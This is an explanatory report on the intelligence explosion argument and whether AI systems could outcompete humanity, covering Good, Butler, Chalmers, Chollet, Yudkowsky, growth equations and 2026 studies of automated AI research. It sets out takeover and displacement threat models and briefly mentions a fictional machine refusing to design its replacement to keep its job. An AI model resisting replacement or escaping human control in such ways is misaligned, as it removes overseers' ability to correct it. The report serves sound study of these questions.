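# Intelligence explosion and competition among ultra-intelligent AI systems

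## The argument and its terms

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence far beyond the human level, caused by machines designing better machines. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea and gave it its best-known form in the 1960s. Some extend it into an argument that such machines could also copy themselves and compete with people for resources, and so could outcompete humanity, possibly within a short time. For a long time, the subject was discussed mainly by philosophers, futurists and science fiction writers. It now has practical importance because AI companies use their current systems to build the next ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that develop them.

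### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultra-intelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultra-intelligent machine could design still better machines. An intelligence explosion would follow, human intelligence would fall far behind, and people would never need to make another invention after the first ultra-intelligent machine. The argument takes up a few lines of a long technical paper that is mostly about how brains store memories and meanings.

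Because the word "all" in the definition covers machine design, an ultra-intelligent machine is by definition better at designing machines than any human engineer. The definition does not guarantee that anyone can build such a machine, or that a second improvement comes as easily as the first. An explosion requires each machine to build the next, but Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this repetition is only implicit in Good's wording.

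Good also made the remark about the last invention conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the passage usually drop this clause, as Gizmodo has observed. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, ends the quotation just before it in *The Singularity* (2010). Good expected to learn the method of control from the machine, but a machine that is not already docile has no reason to reveal it, so some control has to exist before the machine can help with the rest. The novelist Vernor Vinge made a related point in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993, republished by The Decoder), arguing that such a machine would be no more a tool of humankind than humans are tools of rabbits.

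Good was ambivalent about ultra-intelligent machines. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. A few paragraphs later, he estimates the machine's worth at perhaps a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but adds that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he had guessed 1978. Both dates passed without such a machine. His guess about design was more accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn partly through reward and punishment and would handle ordinary language well, although he also imagined tiny radio transmitters connecting the artificial neurons. The missed dates count against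 Good's sense of timing but don't affect the inference, which only concerns what happens once the machine exists. They do cast some doubt on a supporting claim. Good thought it "fairly probable" that whoever could build a machine of ordinary human ability could reach ultra-intelligence at double the cost, but he gave little reason for thinking the gap so small.

### An older idea

A century before Good, Samuel Butler argued in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863) that machines would displace people without needing to outthink them. The piece is a playful letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom beside the plants and animals, in which usefulness to people determines which forms persist, as natural selection does among living things. In his account, people create their own successors by improving machines generation by generation.

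In Butler's letter, people lose their place to machines by coming to depend on them, as more people spend their lives tending machinery. No machine designs another. Butler expected humans to survive as horses and dogs do, and to be treated kindly, because machines would need people to build, feed and repair them. That protection would last until machines developed "reproductive organs" of their own. Butler ends by calling for every machine to be destroyed immediately.

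### More intelligent, faster, more numerous

Chan and colleagues describe a future in which AI systems "outnumber, outpace, and outperform" humans. Each verb refers to a separate process, and much confusion in the debate comes from conflating them.

A machine becomes more intelligent when it can do new kinds of intellectual work, or do the same work better. Chalmers measures intelligence purely by behaviour, leaving aside whether the system understands or feels anything. He also assumes that one scale can rank very different systems, though he admits that others may dispute this.

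A speed explosion is an accelerating rise in how fast machines think. Chalmers considers it logically independent of an intelligence explosion. For example, a mediocre engineer who worked a thousand times faster would produce a thousand times as many designs, but they would still be mediocre. Speed can still shorten the time until the next machine is built, and the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff used this effect to work out a timetable in 1985.

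In a population explosion, the number of AI systems at work rises rapidly. Ten thousand copies of one system can try ten thousand ideas at once, but they may all miss the same one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues against treating numbers as a substitute for ability. Standard economic models of research count researchers as interchangeable units, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and builds a model in which quantity and ability both matter. If AI systems only become cheaper to run, the growing workforce eventually stalls on the tasks that none of its members can do. If they only become able to do more kinds of task, a fixed stock of chips has to be divided among more tasks.

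Many recent mathematical models of an intelligence explosion track efficiency, meaning how much work a given amount of computing power yields. Ord remarks that such models really describe a "labour explosion", but does not dismiss them, because AI systems could also put some of their effort into becoming more intelligent. Growth in labour alone may therefore be a lower bound on what would happen. Tadepalli's result weakens this defence of the models, because they usually start from AI that can already do every research task.

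### How developers train, run and copy an AI system

Today's general-purpose AI systems are neural networks, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes as mathematical structures loosely modelled on the brain, with many connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights are useless at first. During training, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text and other data, and a procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the network's outputs.

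The first and most computationally demanding stage is pre-training, which gives the network its general knowledge. It takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), and Chan and colleagues estimate that current training runs can last three months or more. Further training, often called fine-tuning or post-training, then adapts the network to particular tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

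Training produces a very large file of numbers. To run the system, an operator loads the file onto chips, which compute a response to each request. To copy it, the operator duplicates the file and loads it onto more chips. The long and expensive training happens once, and every copy starts with everything the original learned. People cannot be copied this way, so each new surgeon or engineer must train for many years.

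Copies are easy to make, but each one occupies chips while it runs. Many can already run at once. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, on one famous mathematical problem in September 2026. Lo and Zhao add that copies with the same weights and hardware can fail together.

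Compute is the computing power that developers use to train new systems, run existing ones, and carry out experiments that test ideas for the next. Chips used for one of these jobs are unavailable for the others, so a company running a million AI researchers may have little compute left to test their ideas. Roughly speaking, more compute for training has made systems more intelligent, while more compute for running them has made them faster or allowed more copies to run. This distinction is becoming less clear, because a system that works longer on a question can often answer a harder one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use.

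### The argument in seven steps

Put together, the case that AI could quickly outcompete humanity runs as follows.

1. AI systems reach human skill at designing AI systems.
2. Their improvements feed back, so that each better system contributes more to the next. This process is recursive self-improvement.
3. The gains do not run out early. Each round makes enough further progress possible to keep the process accelerating.
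4. There is much room above the human level.
5. The systems multiply.
6. They compete for compute, energy and money, and the kinds that gain most become more common.
7. Humans lose: resources and decisions on which people depend pass out of their hands for good.

The first four claims imply an intelligence explosion, and the last three imply displacement. Any one of the claims could be false even if the others are true.

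AI systems might remain worse than human designers at some part of AI research, such as judging which line of research deserves a year's work, and still speed up the rest. Improvements in AI would then help produce further improvements, with people still doing some of the work. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, to cover both this case and the one in which AI does all the work.

Even if AI systems have the skill to build better ones, feedback might not follow. Chalmers lists disaster, disinclination and active prevention among the things that could stop a capable system from building a better one. Good had already encountered disinclination in a science fiction story, where a machine refuses to design its replacement because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could gradually improve itself instead. Prevention is harder to dismiss, since governments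 and companies could ban self-improvement, limit its speed or impose pauses.

Feedback can also begin and then die out. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, warns that gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration. The difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the AI workforce. Tadepalli modelled these two trends using data on recent AI progress, holding compute and the number of human researchers fixed, and found that acceleration sustained itself in 49% of simulations. This figure covers only whether AI labour can replace human labour, and not whether a shortage of compute for training or experiments would stop the process anyway.

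Even if progress accelerates, it could hit a ceiling, a level of intelligence that the process cannot exceed. Good raised this possibility in 1962 but thought it unlikely. Ord expects any real explosion to flatten out eventually, which leaves open whether it does so just above human ability or many orders of magnitude beyond it. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion by its pace, as years of advances in months or less, so a short burst that ended at a modest level would qualify under their definition but not under Good's.

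The claims that there will be many ultra-intelligent machines and that they will compete are also separable. The first such machines might need so much compute that only a handful could run. Several might exist but choose not to compete. Good imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit conference and deciding to merge. He preferred a single machine under the United Nations, because he feared conflict between several. A lone machine would remove that danger but could still push humans aside, so competition is not strictly necessary for that outcome. Competition is not sufficient either, because if people control which systems receive chips and electricity, it may reward the systems that serve people best.

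Critics tend to dispute particular steps in the argument. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) sorts the published objections into doubts about the assumed growth, proposed bottlenecks, limits on self-improvement, and complaints about how writers construct and present arguments for catastrophe. Most of these objections concern whether an explosion would happen, and accepting all of them would still leave Butler's worry unanswered.

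Good hoped for an intelligence explosion without displacement, in which machines far beyond human ability remain docile and work on human problems. Chan and colleagues take the dangers seriously but allow that advanced AI could also speed up safety research, and that the spread of AI capabilities among many actors could help preserve checks on power.

It is equally coherent for AI systems to displace humans without an intelligence explosion. Lo and Zhao model Butler's conjecture that machines' dependence on humans would make them kind. In their model, AI lineages compete, each consisting of a system and the copies and successors that inherit its traits. Humans can repair failed systems, favouring the helpful ones. But checking which systems are helpful takes effort, and people who skip it still benefit when others do it. If enough people skip it, and AI can grow without human support, the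 human population can decline to zero. This can happen without any machine continuing to become more intelligent. The model assumes that AI activity directed at its own replication harms people, so it shows that such a decline is possible in principle but gives little indication of how likely it is.

An intelligence explosion would leave people less time to respond to a loss of control. If displacement took decades, people could notice the loss and reverse it while they still ran the power stations and chip factories. If years of progress took months, the loss might be complete before a legislature had finished its hearings.

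## Whether a more intelligent machine is a better designer of machines

Good only implied that each new machine would in turn design a better one. In 2010 Chalmers set this out as a numbered argument so that critics would have to name the step they rejected.

### Three levels and three premises

Chalmers calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His three premises are that people will build AI (the equivalence premise), that AI will lead to AI+ (the extension premise), and that AI+ will lead to AI++ (the amplification premise). He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, provided nothing stops capable designers from using their abilities.

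Chalmers supports the equivalence premise with two arguments. He argues that the brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that even if intelligence almost never evolves, anyone who wonders about it must live in a place where it did.

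Whether the extension premise holds depends on the method used to create intelligence. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot refine the process until it yields geniuses. A perfect simulation of a brain is also no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is easier to extend, because engineers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Today's systems are built with machine learning, which supports the premise.

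### The induction and its weak point

The amplification premise carries the explosion. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ and AI₀ its creator, whether human or machine, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. The argument then runs:

1. AI₀ was able to create AI₁, which is more intelligent than AI₀ by δ.
2. If one system is more intelligent than another by at least δ, it can create something at least δ more intelligent than anything the other can create.
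3. AI₁ is one of the things that AI₀ could create. So AI₁ can create a system, AI₂, that exceeds AI₁ by at least δ.
4. The same reasoning leads from AI₂ to AI₃, and so on, as long as each system does what it can.
5. Enough steps of size δ add up to AI++.

The second step assumes that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. The fifth step depends on how intelligence is measured, because on a different scale the same steps could look smaller and smaller. Chalmers therefore defines δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. If every machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, 49 generations are enough to reach that level. In that case, the thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine, for about fifty generations.

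Chalmers also describes how it could fail. The first gain might be 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. If both cases start from an intelligence of 100, they diverge quickly.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 |

Every machine in the right-hand column designs a better one, as Good described, yet none gets past about 121.4. Intelligence levels off like this whenever each percentage gain is a fixed fraction of the last. If each gain is nine-tenths of the one before, intelligence levels off at about 2.7 times its starting value. At ninety-nine hundredths, it levels off at more than 17,000 times, which most people would call an explosion. So a critic has to show that the gains shrink fast, not just that they shrink.

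The computer scientist Drew McDermott used a shrinking series of this kind to argue that the argument is unsound. Chalmers replied that the definitions already exclude such a series, since each machine must exceed its designer by at least δ. This keeps the argument valid but makes it depend entirely on the proportionality thesis, as Chalmers accepts. He was disappointed that none of the commentators concentrated on that thesis.

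His own brief defence of the thesis is that small differences in design ability among humans seem to produce large differences in what they design. Alan Turing helped to give the world the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. But this example concerns the value of an invention, while the thesis concerns how intelligent the invention is, and Turing's computers were not better designers than he was.

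A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley offered a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone believes this conclusion, although the argument has the same form as Good's. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain may limit the gains. Defenders of Good's argument have to show that designing AI is different from teaching.

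### Doing without a single scale

Many people doubt that intelligence is one quantity. Chalmers therefore restates the argument without the word "intelligence", using two capacities, G and H. G, which might be programming ability, is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more of it. H is a capacity people care about, such as scientific reasoning, and large enough increases in G bring increases in H. Suppose AI₁ has 1.1 times as much G as AI₀. Then AI₂, the best system AI₁ can build, has at least 1.1 times the G of the best system AI₀ could build. Since AI₀ could build AI₁, AI₂ also has at least 1.1 times the G of AI₁, and the induction continues as before.

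This version makes the obstacles easier to sort. Structural obstacles prevent any capacity from amplifying itself. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, they might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or successive gains might shrink. Correlation obstacles let G grow without much improvement in other capacities that matter. Manifestation obstacles, such as a disaster or a ban, stop systems from using abilities they have. Chalmers thought that shrinking gains were the most serious structural obstacle, but that a decision not to continue was the most likely thing to prevent an explosion.

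The idea that a designer might be too simple to start the process is older than Good's paper. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann began to study how a machine could reproduce itself. He concluded that machines below some critical degree of complexity can only build simpler machines, while above it the process can become "explosive". *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) suggests that a similar threshold may apply to language models, and that a system needs a sufficiently complete description of its own workings to cross it. The paper finds that most attempts to have a model improve itself level off after a few rounds, and that the more successful ones rely on human-written tests. Nobody can yet measure the relevant complexity, so the threshold remains an analogy.

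There are already hints of correlation obstacles. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them lead its index of general capability. Chalmers guessed that intelligence might correlate more closely with calculation than with wisdom. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes OpenAI's newest model in almost those terms, saying that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted.

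### Chollet's objection from culture

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, rejected the idea that a mind could design a better mind on its own. In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, he argued that most problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. He reasoned that a clever person who grew up alone in the jungle would achieve little, and that people with exceptional IQs do not take over the world. According to Chollet, no individual can build an AI more intelligent than themselves, but a civilisation can do it over a long time. A superhuman AI would, in his view, be one more contributor to that civilisation, and it could not design its successor alone either. He added that science has advanced at a roughly constant pace, even though people have used tools to make better tools for centuries.

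The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017) published a point-by-point reply by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He noted that chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, yet humans became far more capable than chimpanzees. He thought the limits of human genius were a poor guide to the limits of machines, because all human brains share nearly the same design. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster. Yudkowsky also guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but their computers stayed the same, they might make progress fifty times faster. On that guess, computers would hold the researchers back, but thinking faster would still speed up their work considerably.

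Chollet had also argued that general intelligence cannot exist, citing a theorem that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the theorem averages over worlds that mostly contain no patterns, and that in a world with patterns some methods are more general than others. He gave the example of predicting coin tosses. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance suits one particular coin, while a rule that learns from past tosses suits a coin with any bias. A person is more general still, because they can also notice when heads turns up on every third toss.

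Yudkowsky's favourite example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed what people had learned about the game over centuries. Mastery of Go had seemed to depend on accumulated culture, but the program learned without it.

Yudkowsky is more convincing than Chollet on whether an intelligence explosion is impossible. Even if intelligence needs culture, a machine might acquire that culture quickly, and today's models begin by training on a large part of what people have written. But AlphaGo Zero is a weaker precedent than Yudkowsky suggests. The rules of Go determine who won each game, so the program always had a reliable signal to learn from. No comparable rules determine whether an idea for a new kind of AI system deserves a year's work. Human researchers slowly learn to judge this, mostly from other researchers. Chollet's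 objection may still hold for this kind of judgement, and experiments in 2026 are directly relevant to it.

### AI agents that beat researchers' ideas

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could devise better ways to train other models. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery of users, and invented facts. For each one, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent proposed a method and used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests and disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could read each other's results before trying again. They never saw the test questions and were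 not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and each spent up to eight hours on a method of their own. The researchers covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap in safety, while the researchers closed 20%. Thirty further runs that began from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction.

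The contest was lopsided, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers had to submit an idea without ever seeing it tried, whereas the agents kept the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero once it also had to preserve general abilities. The experiment does show that fast trial and error, guided by a clear score, beats a single educated guess. The agents were also cheaper, at about $4 an hour each to run, compared with the $150 an hour that the researchers earned.

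Another part of the study looks more like Good's loop, because a less capable system did part of the work of finishing a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct all ten behaviours in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it brought that version's score to 65%, close to the 72% of the model Anthropic released. This made Opus 4.8 better behaved but not more intelligent, so it isn't a link in Chalmers's chain.

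*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured skill at designing experiments in AI research. Each model decided which experiments to run on eight problems, and the same second AI system wrote the code for all of them. Sherburn compared the models with the best attempts of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

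These figures come closer than the others to testing the proportionality thesis, because they follow design ability through 20 successive models, but they don't settle it. The models' final scores on the same problems have kept doubling about every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Whether better models are becoming better designers at an increasing rate therefore depends on the measure used, much as Chalmers warned about scales of intelligence.

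### Choosing what to work on

In both of these experiments, people chose the problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which research proposals are worth pursuing. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher saw a clear difference in quality. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was the only model to score above the range that guessing could plausibly produce, and it did so narrowly. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than guessing, although they are among the strongest models on other tests.

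The margin of error is about ten percentage points for each model, so the ranking means little. The standard of correctness is also debatable, because it is the opinion of other researchers rather than the outcome of the research. Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions and filtering. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 did little reasoning and apparently had no web search. A test that allowed more effort might well give higher scores, since Fable 5 rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest.

 

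Models are similarly uneven at research outside AI, though their strengths and weaknesses vary. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design studies better than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions researchers took but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, a proposal that differs from what researchers did next could be better.

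### What an uneven designer does to the induction

In his induction, Chalmers treats the ability to design machines as a single capacity that grows with intelligence, but the 2026 results suggest that it consists of several abilities that grow at different rates. If a good design needs all of them, a machine that is 10% better at running experiments but no better at choosing them will produce a successor that is less than 10% better. The gains may then shrink, as in the right-hand column of the table. People can supply the missing judgement, as they did in most of these experiments, but their speed then limits the process.

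Weak judgement might matter less in building more capable AI than in other research. Much of AI development has a clear score, such as how well a model predicts text or how many programming tasks it completes. An agent that can try 150 ideas also has less need to pick the right one first, provided it has enough chips to test them. The proportionality thesis could therefore hold only for the parts of AI design that a test can score.

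Results are often harder to measure in safety research. frmsaul (2026) points out in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people still have to decide which measures are worth improving, and that some questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on more intelligent models, are hard to reduce to a number. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated research could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI system is trying to deceive them. Chen and colleagues likewise expect that progress on alignment may fall behind progress on capability, where feedback is easier to get. AI systems could become better at designing powerful successors while remaining poor judges of whether those successors are safe.

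## Diminishing returns and the growth equation

Even AI systems that excel at the measurable parts of AI research could run short of improvements to find. Developers tend to make the easy gains first. Tadepalli gives two examples from language models: deleting duplicated text from the training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. Developers can make each discovery only once, and each further gain takes more research than the last. But better software also lets the same chips run a larger AI workforce, which can do more research. Progress speeds up if the extra research more than makes up for the extra difficulty.

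### What reinvested thinking earns

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking power a system gains by using its thinking to improve itself. He introduced the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The number k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled only every two minutes because a small share of them emerged late. If k had been about 0.6% higher, it would have reached 1.0006 without the late neutrons, and the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

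Yudkowsky used k to describe three possible futures for AI, without claiming that AI behaves like uranium. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Returns grow only with the logarithm of the work put in, so a system that puts 1,000 units of thought into improving itself gains about 7, and putting those 7 back in raises the next return by less than 0.01. In an "intelligence combustion", k is just above 1, and AI speeds up the whole economy without any single system pulling ahead of the others. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted a world economy that doubles every one to twelve months. In an "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1, and a system rewrites its software or obtains more computers fast enough to outpace everyone else.

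Yudkowsky defends the idea of an intelligence explosion. He points out that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took for the previous step, so gains in intelligence did not become exponentially harder. He also notes that human discoveries have compounded for thousands of years even though people could never use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI system could use its discoveries to improve its own equivalent of a brain.

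The evolutionary comparison is weak evidence. Yudkowsky himself calls it very oversimplified, and how long natural selection took to change brains is a poor guide to how much research a better training method needs. His point about reinvestment is stronger because it identifies a feedback loop that human science has lacked, but it includes no estimate of the loop's strength. Yudkowsky asked for return curves precise enough that historical evidence could refute them, and economists already had a candidate for such a curve.

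### The equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of how research produces new technology. It can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant during the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. Most recent work on an intelligence explosion adapts its central equation:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In this setting, A is the quality of AI software, usually measured by how much work a given amount of compute yields, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is the amount of research labour. The constant δ is the productivity of researchers and is unrelated to Chalmers's δ.

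The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the speed of progress. In practice, researchers get in each other's way, and some make the same discovery. With λ at 0.75, doubling the workforce makes progress 1.68 times as fast, and with λ at 0.4, only 1.32 times. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that 100 times as much research effort within a year speeds research up by a factor of about 30, and calls this estimate conservative. It corresponds to a λ of about 0.74.

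The exponent β (beta) captures how much harder ideas become to find. Its effect is easiest to see in the growth rate, the percentage by which software improves in a given time. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives:

growth rate = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If the workforce stays the same size and β is above zero, the growth rate falls as the software improves. With β at 0.5, each doubling of A takes 41% longer than the one before. Human researchers can therefore keep the growth rate steady only if their number keeps increasing.

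Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the company's compute, C, stays fixed. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the workforce is L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with A whenever λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. When r is exactly 1, software improves exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. When r is below 1, progress slows.

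Researchers can measure the same ratio, r, before AI does any research. If software is improving at a steady rate, it doubles r times each time research effort doubles. If r is 2, for example, software improves fourfold with each doubling of effort.

This report uses r for λ/β, as Chan and colleagues do. Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. The two are easy to confuse because both exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, but their values usually differ. When λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, for example, λ/β is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.25.

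*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains the threshold with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. A single researcher needs two papers, and so two months, to double the software's efficiency. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling needs three papers, they finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it needs six, they take three months, and progress slows even though the workforce has doubled. If it needs four, they take two months again, and the pace stays the same.

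### Two worked cases

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. The effects of small differences in λ and β therefore compound over successive doublings. In both cases in the table, β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months. Each doubling takes 16% less time than the last when λ is 0.75 (r = 1.5), and 7% more when λ is 0.4 (r = 0.8).

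| Doubling | Months it takes if r = 1.5 | Total months if r = 1.5 | Months it takes if r = 0.8 | Total months if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 5.0 | 11.0 | 6.4 | 12.4 |
| 5th | 3.0 | 21.9 | 7.9 | 34.6 |
| 10th | 1.3 | 31.0 | 11.2 | 83.6 |
| 20th | 0.2 | 36.5 | 22.4 | 250.8 |

When r is 1.5, software becomes a million times as efficient in about three years. The shrinking periods add up to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.841), or about 38 months, at which point A reaches infinity in the equation. This is called singular growth, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally. Physical limits must eventually push r below 1. The equation also treats each improvement as helping with the next one instantly, but a new system takes time to build. A curve of this shape could still describe AI progress well for a while, and most of the change would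 happen in that period.

When r is 0.8, the same millionfold improvement takes about 21 years. This outcome is usually called a "fizzle", though the slowdown is more gradual than that word suggests. Every doubling in this equation still arrives eventually, whereas machines in Chalmers's example of halving gains never got past 121.4. Progress can also be quick at first. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, assuming automation has already made research much faster. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in less than a year before the slowdown becomes obvious.

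### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks accelerating growth is a much stronger assumption than its defenders admit. His paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad first argues that a claim of such growth needs extraordinary evidence, and that a period of rapid growth is not enough, because rapid growth often ends. A well-known model from 1960 projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. In the projections that Thorstad cites, it instead levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

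Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find, and he cites data to support it. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, but growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. In computing, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry had to spend far more on research to sustain the trend. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with AI would not remove this difficulty, because the problems themselves get harder regardless of who works on them.

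Two further reasons are obstacles that more ideas may not overcome. First, a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can be eliminated but the rest cannot be reduced, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. Second, energy, money and the laws of physics impose limits.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent over that period, and Thorstad asks anyone who believes they did to explain what "intelligent"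 means.

### Why falling productivity does not settle the matter

Thorstad's research data are compatible with acceleration. Productivity is progress per unit of effort, so progress can speed up while productivity falls if effort grows fast enough. In the growth equation, productivity falls whenever β is above zero.

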